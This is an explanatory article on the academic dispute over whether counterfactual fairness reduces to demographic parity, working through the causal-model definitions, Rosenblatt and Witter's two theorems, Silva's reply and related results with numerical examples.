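# The claim that counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity

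## The two definitions and the claim that they coincide

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging the predictions that algorithms make about people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, counted a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group, such as another race or sex. Demographic parity, an older and much simpler standard, requires only that predictions have the same distribution in every group, so that a lender approves the same share of men as of women. Rosenblatt and Witter (2023), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two standards are nearly equivalent. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, disagreed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

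The dispute matters because counterfactual fairness is much harder to check than demographic parity. Anyone with a list of predictions and a record of group membership can check demographic parity, but checking counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of how group membership affects schooling, income, test scores and whatever else goes into the prediction. People who know the field may well disagree about that model. If both standards pick out the same predictors, the causal model adds nothing. At least one later work, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), cites the equivalence as an established result and rejects counterfactual fairness partly because of it. Its argument is that demographic parity handles proxy discrimination badly and explains little, so counterfactual fairness must share both faults.

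### Demographic parity

Some notation first. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which predictions should not unfairly depend; here it takes the value 0 or 1. X stands for the other things on record about a person, Y for the real outcome (whether she repays the loan) and Ŷ for the predictor, the rule whose outputs are up for judgment. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the condition

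P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1).

For a yes-or-no decision this means equal acceptance rates. For a score, the whole spread has to match, and equal averages are not enough.

Demographic parity does not restrict who within a group gets which prediction. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that satisfies parity by admitting equal proportions of men and women, even if all the women it admits faced few barriers. The paper also objects that parity does not account for qualifications, which could be unfair if applicants from one group are better qualified.

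### Counterfactuals in a causal model

Kusner and colleagues use a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to compute what a prediction would have been if a person had belonged to another group. It starts from a structural causal model, which consists of the observed variables, a set of background variables U (unobserved factors that no observed variable causes), and one equation for each observed variable, giving its value in terms of its causes. Once the values of U are fixed, the equations determine the values of all the observed variables. An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant, much as an experimenter assigns a treatment instead of letting the patient choose. The other equations stay the same.

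A counterfactual about a particular person then takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the person's U from what one has observed about her. If the evidence does not pin U down, this gives a probability distribution over its possible values.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with the other value.
3. Prediction: run the remaining equations with the inferred U and read off the result.

The result is a potential outcome X_a, the value that X would take for this person if A were set to a. Her U stays the same in the counterfactual, so X_a describes her rather than a typical member of the other group.

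### The 2017 definition

With that machinery in place, a predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every combination of features x and group a that a person might have, every possible prediction y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a).

A predictor is counterfactually fair if, given the causal model and what has been observed about a person, the distribution of her prediction would be the same had her protected attribute been different. Both distributions condition on the same evidence, including her actual group, and differ only in the group she is imagined to belong to.

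The definition compares distributions because U may remain uncertain after the first step. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version that requires the two predictions to be equal with probability one, but did not adopt it because they found it less elegant. The stricter version would also forbid independent random noise in a predictor, and they thought it unclear whether such noise is unfair. The formula does not include the real outcome Y, so a predictor can satisfy it without being accurate. As Silva remarks, a predictor that flips a coin is counterfactually fair, though it is not useful.

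Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper gives the simplest way to build a useful predictor that is counterfactually fair. It shows that any function of variables that A does not cause, directly or through other variables, is counterfactually fair. Changing A alters only A and the variables downstream of it, so variables that are not downstream keep their distribution, as does anything computed from them alone. The background variables U are never downstream of anything observed, so one can estimate U for each person and fit the predictor to those estimates.

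The paper uses the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges extra for red cars makes members of that race pay more because they prefer red. An insurer that could price on aggressiveness itself would not, because in this model race has no effect on aggressiveness.

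Lemma 1 gives only a sufficient condition. A predictor can also use variables downstream of A and still be counterfactually fair if the overall influence of A cancels out, but Kusner and colleagues do not expect this to happen in general.

### A test-score example

Suppose that scores on some exam follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in group 0, written N(0,1), and N(2,1) in group 1. Suppose also that an analyst assumes the equation

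X = 2A + U,

where U follows N(0,1) and is independent of A. According to this equation, membership of group 1 adds exactly two points to anybody's score, and U collects everything else, such as preparation, talent and luck.

The predictor Ŷ = X, which uses the raw score as its prediction, violates both definitions. Its predictions average 0 in group 0 and 2 in group 1, so demographic parity fails. With a pass mark of 1, about 16% of group 0 would pass, compared with about 84% of group 1. Counterfactual fairness can be tested on a woman in group 0 who scored 1. Abduction gives 1 = 2 × 0 + U, so U = 1. Changing A to 1 while keeping U fixed gives X = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Her prediction would have been 3 instead of 1, so counterfactual fairness also fails.

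With Ŷ = X − 2A instead, her actual prediction is 1 − 0 = 1 and her counterfactual prediction is 3 − 2 = 1. The two predictions match for everyone, because X − 2A equals U under the assumed equation and Lemma 1 covers any function of U. Demographic parity also holds, because U follows N(0,1) in both groups. A pass mark of 1 now lets through about 16% of each.

The fair predictor uses A, while the unfair one ignores it. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear version of the red-car case, where a regression on car colour alone is unfair, but adding race makes it fair. This result counts against "fairness through unawareness", the practice of trying to achieve fairness by dropping protected attributes from the inputs.

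A harder case is that people with equal scores can receive different predictions. A man in group 1 who also scored 1 has U = −1, so his prediction is −1, two points below the woman's, and he might well complain. Kusner and colleagues discuss the same situation using the equation X = A + U. They answer that this compares two different people, with different background variables, who merely happen to have the same X. Had the man belonged to group 0, he would have scored −1, and his prediction would still have been −1. Whether that satisfies him depends on whether he accepts the equation used to calculate the counterfactual score.

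The scores give only the two distributions, N(0,1) and N(2,1). It is an assumption that group membership adds the same two points to each person's score, and Silva's reply relies on other equations that fit the same data. The equivalence is still tempting because an analyst can get X − 2A without a causal model, by subtracting each group's average from its members' scores.

### What data can and cannot settle

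A large enough sample of predictions will show whether demographic parity holds, because it is a property of groups. Counterfactual fairness is harder to check because it concerns individuals, and nobody can observe the same individual in both groups. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, find counterfactual fairness intuitive but say this problem is the main limit on its use. They consider group measures such as demographic parity less intuitive but easier to observe.

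More data would not remove the difficulty. Kusner and colleagues warned in 2017 that even experiments on every variable generally could not prove a set of structural equations wrong, since infinitely many sets of equations produce the same observable distribution. They recommended treating a model that has passed every available test as a conjecture, open to revision. Silva concedes more. He recalls that the statistician Philip Dawid called counterfactual assumptions metaphysical, and says he shares Dawid's distaste for them where a problem can do without them, but he does not think counterfactual fairness can.

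Pearl sorts causal questions onto three rungs of a ladder: association (how do predictions differ between the groups in the data?), intervention (what would predictions be if we set A to 1 for everybody?) and counterfactual (what would this person's prediction have been if her A had been 1, given what we know about her?). Answers on a lower rung do not in general settle questions on a higher one. Silva places demographic parity on the lowest rung and counterfactual fairness on the highest, and he expects any reduction of one to the other to rely on an unstated counterfactual assumption.

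A condition on the middle rung of the causal ladder would require P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 0)) to equal P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = 1)), where "do" marks a value set from outside. Kusner and colleagues found this condition too weak because it constrains only an average. It would still hold if half the population lost heavily by belonging to their group while the other half gained as much. The claim that no such cancelling occurs is itself counterfactual.

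### The two theorems and the reply

Rosenblatt and Witter offer a theorem for each direction. They hold that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, provided that the background variables are independent of the protected attributes, a requirement they call Criteria 3. Conversely, they hold that one can trivially modify any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity to satisfy counterfactual fairness. They conclude that the two standards are "basically equivalent". They also report experiments in which two simple algorithms built for demographic parity do better than three existing algorithms for counterfactual fairness.

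Saying that an algorithm can be modified to meet a standard is a weaker claim than saying that it already meets it. Silva complains that he cannot always tell which claim is being made, or what "basically" means. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* repeats the original's "can be modified" but then concludes, without qualification, that the two standards are equivalent. Silva accepts the step from counterfactual fairness to parity for a special case of the 2017 definition, but rejects the step from parity to counterfactual fairness.

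The exchange has been slow and rather one-sided. Rosenblatt and Witter posted their preprint in August 2022 and last revised it in March 2023. The paper was part of the special track on AI for social impact at AAAI 2023, a large artificial intelligence conference, whose proceedings came out that June. Silva's note followed in February 2024. He wrote that he did not want to single out one paper, and that he was responding because the conference's reviewers had failed to catch the misunderstanding. He thanked Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and Chris Russell, his coauthors on the 2017 paper, for their comments, but he is the note's only author and took responsibility for any mistakes.

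Neither Rosenblatt nor Witter appears to have answered it in public. As of May 2026, no title in the publication list on Kusner's website took up the dispute. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) describe the link between the two standards as a source of debate and cite both sides. They treat Silva's note as the latest result and take it to show that parity across the whole population does not suffice for counterfactual fairness.

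## When counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 5, which states that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, has held up better than their other theorem. Its short proof relies on Criteria 3, the independence of U and A, which the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness does not require.

### The proof of Theorem 5

The proof starts from the fairness equation,

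P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a),

which holds separately for every set of features x. Multiply both sides by P(X = x | A = a), the share of group a that has those features, and add up over all x. The features drop out, which leaves

P(Ŷ_a = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | A = a).

The left side describes the predictions that members of group a receive, and the right side describes the predictions the same people would have received as members of group a′. The argument so far uses only the definition, and the result is not yet demographic parity, which compares group a with the actual members of group a′, who may be quite different people.

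Criteria 3 closes the gap. With A fixed at a′, the prediction Ŷ_a′ depends only on U and on any random noise inside the predictor. If U is independent of A, then Ŷ_a′ has the same distribution among the people who are really in group a as among those who are really in group a′:

P(Ŷ_a′ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | A = a′).

The right side now describes people whose group is unchanged, so it equals P(Ŷ = y | A = a′). Together, the two steps imply that the predictions have the same distribution in both groups.

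Rosenblatt and Witter's own version omits the last step. They use Criteria 3 to drop the conditioning on A from both sides of the averaged equation, which gives P(Ŷ_a = y) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y), and conclude that demographic parity holds. This equation is still an interventional condition, on the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. Using Criteria 3 a second time turns it into a statement about the observed groups, so their conclusion follows.

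The theorem also provides a simple test, since a predictor that violates parity cannot be counterfactually fair. The test is reliable only if Criterion 3 holds, because a gap in predictions between the groups may mean either that the predictor is unfair or that the background variables differ between the groups.

### The case for Criteria 3

Kusner and colleagues' definition of background variables rules out an effect of A on U, but not an effect of U on A or a correlation between U and any unobserved factors that determine A. Rosenblatt and Witter fill this gap by observing that "all causal models we are aware of" also have no arrows into A, though they acknowledge that the 2017 definition does not state this.

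This seems fair as an observation about practice. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) lists the independence of A and U as its first assumption and calls it very common in the fairness literature. The 2017 paper's own models of law school success make the latent variables independent of race and sex. Silva replies that it doesn't matter what most published diagrams assume. He argues that papers introducing a new concept keep their examples simple, and that counterfactual fairness has always required ordinary causal modelling, which includes allowing for the possibility that A is not ignorable.

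Rosenblatt and Witter's other reason is moral. In their view, protected attributes capture what a person can't control, while latent variables capture what they can, which may fairly count in a decision. If the latent variables depended on race, a person's inherent "worthiness" would depend on race too. This is a reason to want a model that satisfies Criteria 3, but it isn't evidence that any particular model does. Latent variables also aren't always within a person's control. In a policing example from the 2017 paper, U stands for the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that influence where people live and how likely the police are to arrest them.

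### Earlier and later proofs

The implication was known before Rosenblatt and Witter posted their preprint. Section S2 of the 2017 paper's supplement, titled "Relation to Demographic Parity", generalizes the test-score example. If X = αA + e_X and the error term e_X is independent of A, then a predictor that uses only e_X satisfies demographic parity. Lemma 2 extends this to predictors with more inputs, provided that A and X determine every background variable the predictor uses, and that every observed variable it uses is independent of A given those background variables. The lemma omits the assumption that the background variables are independent of A, which appears in the paragraph before it. Kusner and colleagues conclude that one can think of counterfactual fairness as a "counterfactual analog of demographic parity".

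Silva complains that Rosenblatt and Witter ignored this section, though he admits that its writing should have been clearer. Rosenblatt and Witter do acknowledge in a footnote that Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, had independently proved the implication several months earlier. That paper's Proposition 6 covers causal models in which the background variables are independent of one another and the protected attributes share no causes with other variables. Any predictor that is counterfactually fair under such a model satisfies demographic parity on the data that the model fits.

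*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that is easier to picture. It pairs each person with a counterfactual counterpart in the other group. If no feature in X causes A, and the hidden causes of A are independent of the hidden causes of X, then the counterparts of group 0 have the same distribution of features as the real group 1. A counterfactually fair predictor gives the same prediction to both members of every pair, so its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. This is Proposition 16 in the January 2023 revision, which adds that the converse fails in general. The paper credits Plecko and Meinshausen with noticing the link between causal and observational fairness in 2020.

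A more recent proof concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in autumn 1973 admitted about 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) model sex as a possible influence on both choice of department and admission, and department as an influence on admission. They prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when there is no confounding (no hidden common causes). They then show that the proof also holds when a hidden factor affects both department and admission, because that factor is still independent of sex, which is all the proof requires. In either model, a gap as large as Berkeley's means that the decisions were not counterfactually fair in the 2017 sense.

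### When the data do not reveal U

Kusner and colleagues warn in section S2 that demographic parity "will not follow" if A and X do not determine the error term. This is consistent with Theorem 5, which has no such condition, because the warning applies to an estimate of U rather than to U itself. When U is uncertain, the 2017 algorithm averages the predictor over the values of U that are compatible with a person's record and uses the average as her score.

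A small example, which comes from none of these papers, shows the difference. Let U follow N(0,1) in both groups, and let

X = 2A + U + noise,

where the noise has mean 0, with variance 1 in group 0 and variance 3 in group 1. As in the test-score example, the predictor Ŷ = U would satisfy both standards and put about 16% of each group above 1. But now nobody can compute it, because the noise hides U. The reported score is the expected value of U given x and a, which works out as

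x/2 in group 0 and (x − 2)/4 in group 1.

X has variance 2 in group 0 and 4 in group 1. The score therefore has variance 2/4 = 1/2 in group 0 and 4/16 = 1/4 in group 1. About 7.9% of group 0 scores above 1, compared with 2.3% of group 1. A noisier measurement shrinks the estimate further towards the average, so fewer people get extreme scores.

The score violates demographic parity, but it also violates counterfactual fairness, so Theorem 5 does not apply to it. The noise is an unobserved cause of X, which makes it a background variable. It can be written as ε in group 0 and √3 × ε in group 1, where ε follows N(0,1) and is independent of U and A. A woman in group 0 with X = 2 has a score of 1. Given her record, U and ε each average 1, so in group 1 her score would have averaged (1 + 1.73)/4, or about 0.68, instead of 1.

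The problem in the example comes from the unequal noise in the two groups. If the noise were equal, the score would be a multiple of U + ε and would satisfy both standards, even though U would be just as hidden.

Generali Lince and colleagues instead redraw the noise when they compute the counterfactual. They also assume that the latent variable, a student's ability in their running example, is recoverable. They prove that counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity among students of equal ability. Because ability is independent of group in their model, parity at every level of ability implies parity overall.

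### Causes of the protected attribute

The implication fails when the model includes a cause of A that is not listed as protected. Let W be such a cause, taking the value 0 or 1, and let the predictor be Ŷ = W. Changing A does not change W, so the predictor is counterfactually fair by Lemma 1. But if W equals 1 for 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 0, then so does Ŷ, which violates demographic parity. The second step of the proof of Theorem 5 fails here because the background variables that determine W also affect A, so they are not independent of A.

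Kusner and colleagues discuss this case in the 2017 paper, with race as the protected attribute and the mother's race as its cause. If the cause is not protected, they write, "Counterfactual fairness allows for the use of it in the definition of Ŷ". If that seems counterintuitive, they argue, the fault lies with the choice of protected attributes. They add that "typically we should expect set A to be closed under ancestral relationships", meaning that the causes of a protected attribute should normally be protected too.

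Fawkes and colleagues read this passage as "an explicit requirement". If they are right, the counterexample violates it. Silva denies that there was ever such a requirement. He says that choosing which attributes to protect is a value judgement, and that the definition takes this choice as given. He explains that the paragraph grew out of a discussion with reviewers of an earlier submission, and he takes the blame for its confusing presentation. The wording favours Silva, since "typically" suggests advice and the formal definition doesn't mention the causes of A. Still, the counterexample fails for anyone who follows the advice, because Ŷ = W is plainly unfair when W is also protected.

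Following the advice is not always possible. Fawkes and colleagues point out that in many Western countries the race a child is born into is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the protected attributes only moves the correlation back a generation. A similar problem arises with photographs. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) argues that a sensitive attribute in an image is a visible characteristic, which other attributes can influence, whereas race or sex in a table of records usually has no causes in the model. The paper proves that a hidden attribute correlated with A but not caused by it can break the link between counterfactual and group fairness. The obstacle is the same, although the paper's group standard compares error rates rather than acceptance rates.

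*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) describes a way to split an observed disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects, with the spurious part coming from confounders such as birthplace. In these terms, the gap between 80% and 30% is entirely spurious, and counterfactual fairness does not remove it. *FairPFN* (2025), which contrasts the 2017 approach with a later framework that lets protected attributes correlate with confounders, describes spurious effects as legally admissible. Someone who thinks a lender may use W will not see the failure of parity as a defect.

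### Selection into the data

Protecting every cause of A does not help if the data cover only some of the population. Under Criteria 3, A is ignorable, meaning that it is independent of the potential outcomes X_a, as it would be if it were assigned at random. Fawkes and colleagues apply this to law school applicants. If the male applicants had been born female, they would all still have gone to college, taken the entrance exam and applied, with the same distribution of grades as the actual female applicants. This is doubtful if society steers women away from law, and almost certainly false for the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education.

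Fawkes and colleagues are willing to treat birth sex as nearly random in the population as a whole, but it may not be random among applicants. As an invented example, suppose half of all men and half of all women have strong grades, and sex has no effect on anyone's grades. Men apply at a rate of 20% whatever their grades, while women apply at a rate of 20% if they have strong grades and 5% if they don't. Then 50% of male applicants and 80% of female applicants have strong grades. A predictor that reports whether an applicant has strong grades is counterfactually fair, because changing anyone's sex would not change their grades, but it violates demographic parity among applicants.

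Corollary 7 of Fawkes and colleagues' paper gives the general rule. If A is ignorable in the whole population, then all predictors that are counterfactually fair under the true causal model satisfy parity in the selected data if and only if A is also ignorable within the selected data. A census or a random sample would meet this condition. Otherwise the effects on selection would have to cancel out exactly, and Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect that of law school applicants.

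A cannot be ignorable within the popular Adult dataset, which contains every person in a set of US census records who meets certain rules, such as having worked a positive number of hours. A woman who meets the rules is therefore certain to be included, but women overall are a little under half as likely as men to be included. If A were ignorable within the dataset, a woman who meets the rules would have to be more than twice as likely to be included had she been a man, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

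None of this refutes Theorem 5, which applies to whatever model the analyst assumes. Suppose an analyst sees only the law school applicants in the invented example and fits a standard model with independent background variables. She will notice that the women have better grades, attribute the difference to sex and correct for it. Her predictor will satisfy parity among applicants, as Proposition 6 guarantees, but it will do so by lowering women's scores to remove an advantage that their sex did not cause. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that in many settings such models achieve only demographic parity. Their conclusion is close to Rosenblatt and Witter's, but it is a criticism of badly specified models, not of the definition of counterfactual fairness.

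Silva calls the paper excellent and agrees that selection matters, but he disputes one of its examples, in which an applicant has a severe disability that halves the hours she can study. She is probably exceptional to have applied at all, yet Fawkes and colleagues say that the usual model would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can use both her actual score and the higher score she would have had without the disability, which puts her at or above any non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. This is correct but does not fully answer the objection, because a model that assumes ignorability among applicants will still match the average disabled applicant to the average non-disabled one, however exceptional the disabled applicants are as a group.

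### Allowing some effects of A

The Berkeley figures also show why someone might want a standard that permits a gap between groups. The original investigators found no significant difference between the sexes in admission rates within departments, but women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Under the 2017 definition, this route from sex to rejection counts as unfair like any other, and Bhadane and colleagues criticize the definition for leading to the same misleading verdict as parity.

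The 2017 supplement offers a path-dependent version for such cases. If we regard the choice of department as the applicant's own, we can hold it at its actual value and require only that the admission decision would have been the same had her sex been different. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, both regardless of sex, and three quarters of the men apply to the first and three quarters of the women to the second. The decisions satisfy the path-dependent version, but the university admits 50% of the men and 30% of the women. Bhadane and colleagues show that, without confounding, we can test from the data only whether admission is independent of sex within each department.

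Path-dependent fairness is a more permissive standard, so it is not a counterexample to Theorem 5. But it limits what one can say about counterfactual fairness as a family of definitions, and Silva faults Rosenblatt and Witter for not discussing it. His conclusion that counterfactual fairness does not imply demographic parity concerns that wider family and models in which A has causes. He accepts their result ("One direction is clearly correct") for the basic case, in which the predictor uses only background variables that are independent of A and every effect of A counts as unfair.

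## Whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness

Rosenblatt and Witter's Theorem 4 covers the opposite direction from Theorem 5. It states that one can modify a predictor that satisfies demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair. The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the disagreement with Silva is about what this modification achieves.

### The proof of Theorem 4

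Start with a predictor Ŷ′ that satisfies parity and computes its output from a person's features x and group a. Treat that output as the person's background variable:

u = Ŷ′(x, a).

We then define a new predictor that returns u. Changing a to a′ while keeping u fixed doesn't change its output, so the actual and counterfactual predictions are equal and the predictor is counterfactually fair. Criteria 3 also holds, because u is another name for Ŷ′, which has the same distribution in every group.

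The modification does not change anyone's prediction, so a lender that adopted it would approve and reject the same applicants as before. The only change is that the output now counts as a fact about the applicant that her group did not affect.

The counterfactual step also works for a predictor that violates parity. Suppose a lender approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Its output equals A, so u = A. If we change A and keep u fixed, the prediction stays the same, so this lender also passes the test. The proof uses parity only to satisfy Criteria 3, which this lender violates because its u differs between the groups. The 2017 definition does not include Criteria 3, and without it the same argument would imply that every predictor is counterfactually fair.

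### A causal model of one's own choosing

Rosenblatt and Witter call the modification in their proof trivial and explain that they start with only a predictor and "can build a causal model of our choice". They acknowledge that Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues had already shown in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) that the implication can fail when the causal model is given along with the predictor. They do not dispute that result and present their own as covering a different setting.

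Read this way, the theorem is true. The proof omits how the features X arise from u and A, which a structural causal model has to specify. One can fill this gap by assigning A at random, drawing u from the distribution of predictions that the groups share, and then drawing X from the records of people in group A whose prediction was u. The randomness in that last draw is a second background variable. This model reproduces the observed data exactly, and changing A in it never changes the prediction. For the test-score predictor X − 2A, it recovers the equation X = 2A + u. Together with Theorem 5, this means that a predictor satisfies parity if and only if it is counterfactually fair in some causal model that fits the data and meets Criteria 3.

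But showing that a predictor is fair in some causal model is much weaker than showing that it is fair in the model we believe to be true. Kusner and colleagues start with a causal model, which should rest on knowledge of the subject, and look for predictors that are fair in it. Theorem 4 starts with the predictor and constructs a model in which it is fair. A lender allowed to choose a model this way could defend any predictor that approved equal shares of each group.

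Silva objects to the "conflation of mathematical constructs with latent variables that have causal semantics". One of his examples is a person's percentile within her group. For any continuous score, this percentile is evenly spread between 0 and 100 in both groups, so it is independent of A, and together with A it determines the score. We can calculate that the woman in group 0 who scored 1 is at about the 84th percentile, but it doesn't follow that she would have been at the 84th percentile of group 1 had she belonged to it. The second claim is causal, and calling the percentile a background variable assumes it is true.

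He also points out that the modified predictor gives the same output as the original, so if the theorem shows that the modified predictor is fair, the original must be fair too, even if its designer never considered a latent variable. Silva also regards the badly specified models in Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic's paper as a counterexample to Theorem 4, since they achieve parity but not fairness. They are a counterexample only if the theorem concerns the true model rather than a model of one's choosing.

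Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, defines fairness criteria relative to the causal model of whoever applies them, so two parties with different models can disagree about whether a predictor meets the same criterion. If their models fit the same data, they will agree about demographic parity but may still disagree about counterfactual fairness.

The doctoral thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* rejects counterfactual fairness partly on the grounds that it is equivalent to demographic parity, and also criticizes it for requiring a causal graph. These criticisms conflict, because if the two standards were equivalent in the sense that the argument requires, checking demographic parity would be enough and nobody would need the graph.

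### The correlation that nobody can observe

Silva's main counterexample assumes that A is ignorable and shows that this is not enough. In the test-score example, let X_0 be the score a person would get in group 0 and X_1 the score she would get in group 1. Suppose they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, where X_0 follows N(0,1) and X_1 follows N(2,1). The equation X = 2A + U makes X_1 two points higher than X_0 for everyone, so ρ = 1. A more general model has two background variables, U_0 and U_1, with correlation ρ, and sets X = U_0 in group 0 and X = 2 + U_1 in group 1. Both variables are independent of A, so Criteria 3 holds whatever ρ is.

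As before, the predictor X − 2A follows N(0,1) in both groups. If a school admits everyone whose prediction is above 0.5, it admits 30.9% of each group. The woman in group 0 who scored 1 has a prediction of 1, so the school admits her. Given that X_0 = 1, if she had been in group 1, her score would have followed N(2 + ρ, 1 − ρ²). Subtracting 2 gives a counterfactual prediction that follows N(ρ, 1 − ρ²).

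| ρ | Her prediction had she been in group 1 | Her chance of admission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 1 | 100% |
| 0.8 | N(0.8, 0.36) | 69.1% |
| 0 | N(0, 1) | 30.9% |
| −1 | exactly −1 | 0% |

All four cases produce the same observable data and could not be distinguished even by an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups. The predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if ρ = 1.

A correlation of −1 is far-fetched, but a correlation below 1 is plausible. Suppose group 0 attends schools that teach by rote and group 1 attends schools that teach by discussion. A pupil who does well in one kind of school would probably do well in the other, but hardly anyone would expect pupils to rank in exactly the same order in both.

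When ρ lies strictly between −1 and 1, a predictor computed from the score and the group is counterfactually fair only if it gives everyone the same prediction. A person with a given score in group 0 might have had any score in group 1, so her prediction would have to match the prediction for every one of those scores. A prediction based on the average of X_0 and X_1 would be fair, but the record contains only one of the two scores for each person.

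*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves a similar result for causal models in which every variable is discrete. In almost all such models, a predictor based on the recorded features is counterfactually fair only if it ignores every feature that A affects. If A affects them all, only a constant predictor is fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a comparable result about college admissions. Under one prominent definition of causal fairness, a college choosing the best policy allowed would have to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. These results weigh against the claimed equivalence because parity is far less restrictive, but they also make the causal definitions less appealing.

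A predictor can satisfy demographic parity and still be far from counterfactually fair. For a yes-or-no decision, there are four kinds of people: those the school would admit in either group, in neither, only in group 0, or only in group 1. Equal admission rates require the last two kinds to be equally common, whereas counterfactual fairness requires that neither exist. If both groups have an admission rate of 30.9%, each of those two kinds could make up as much as 30.9% of the population, so the decision could depend on group membership for about 62% of people. If the rate is 50%, it could depend on group membership for everyone.

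Fawkes and Evans analyse this two-variable case and generalize it. They prove that no set of independence conditions, of which parity is one, limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change with A. They also prove that counterfactual fairness holds in only a measure-zero subset of the discrete models that satisfy the independence conditions it implies. Roughly, this means that a model picked at random from those discrete models would almost never be counterfactually fair.

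The measure-zero result is a reason not to infer fairness from parity, but it does not show that fairness is improbable in any particular case, because nobody picks causal models at random. An analyst may have good reasons to believe that group membership adds the same amount to everyone's score, but those reasons have to come from knowledge of the subject matter.

### When a shared error term closes the gap

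If the analyst does assume X = 2A + U, the converse holds for a large class of predictors. Consider any linear predictor

Ŷ = bX + cA + d.

The predictor's average is d in group 0 and 2b + c + d in group 1. Parity requires these to be equal, so c = −2b, and the predictor becomes b(X − 2A) + d, or bU + d. A does not affect the error term U, so the predictor is counterfactually fair even though the analyst imposed only parity.

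Silva works through a similar case in which A is continuous. He says it shows only that parity implies counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions. Here the assumption is that the error term U is the same for every value of A, which fixes ρ at 1. If each value of A had its own error term, as in the two-variable model above, the derivation would still produce X − 2A, but the result would generally be unfair. Silva allows that other causal assumptions might also make parity a way of finding fair predictors, but he doubts that this would be any easier in practice than using the error terms directly.

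Even with a shared error term, demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness unless the predictor is restricted. Suppose a school admits members of group 0 if U is above 0.5 and members of group 1 if U is below −0.5. It admits 30.9% of each group, so parity holds, but it takes the strongest candidates from one group and the weakest from the other. Everyone it admits would have been rejected in the other group. Parity does imply counterfactual fairness if predictions never fall as scores rise within either group. People at the same percentile of their groups then get the same prediction under parity, and with ρ = 1 a person would be at the same percentile in either group.

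### Which group standard fits which causal graph

Anthis and Veitch ask which group standard, if any, is equivalent to counterfactual fairness under a given causal graph. Besides demographic parity, they consider equalized odds, which requires predictions to be independent of A among people with the same real outcome, and calibration, which requires real outcomes to be independent of A among people with the same prediction. The answer depends on how the bias got into the data:

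- With measurement error, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity. In their example, race affects whether the police and courts record a crime, but not whether a person commits one.
- With selection on the outcome, it is equivalent to equalized odds. For instance, medical data may cover only people who had laboratory tests, which depends both on whether they have the disease and on their socioeconomic status.
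- With selection on the predictors, it is equivalent to calibration. A bank's data, for example, may cover only people who became customers, which depends on their finances and their group.

A counterfactually fair predictor uses only the part of the record that A does not affect. In the measurement-error graph, this part is statistically independent of A, so the predictor satisfies demographic parity. Selection can make the two statistically dependent, as it did among the law school applicants.

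Anthis and Veitch illustrated this with the Adult dataset, to which they added a simulated protected attribute and each kind of bias in turn. They then measured how far a counterfactually fair predictor was from meeting each group standard, where 0 means that it met the standard exactly:

| Source of bias | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
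| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, the gap nearly disappears only for the standard that the theory predicts. The experiment tests whether counterfactual fairness leads to the matching group standard. The converse, that the group standard implies counterfactual fairness, rests on the theorem and its assumptions.

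One assumption is that A has no common causes with the other variables. Another is that the association between A and the outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that once we know a person's group, only the part of her record that A does not affect gives further information about the outcome. This rules out many ordinary cases, such as when discrimination lowers people's qualifications, which then reduces their earnings.

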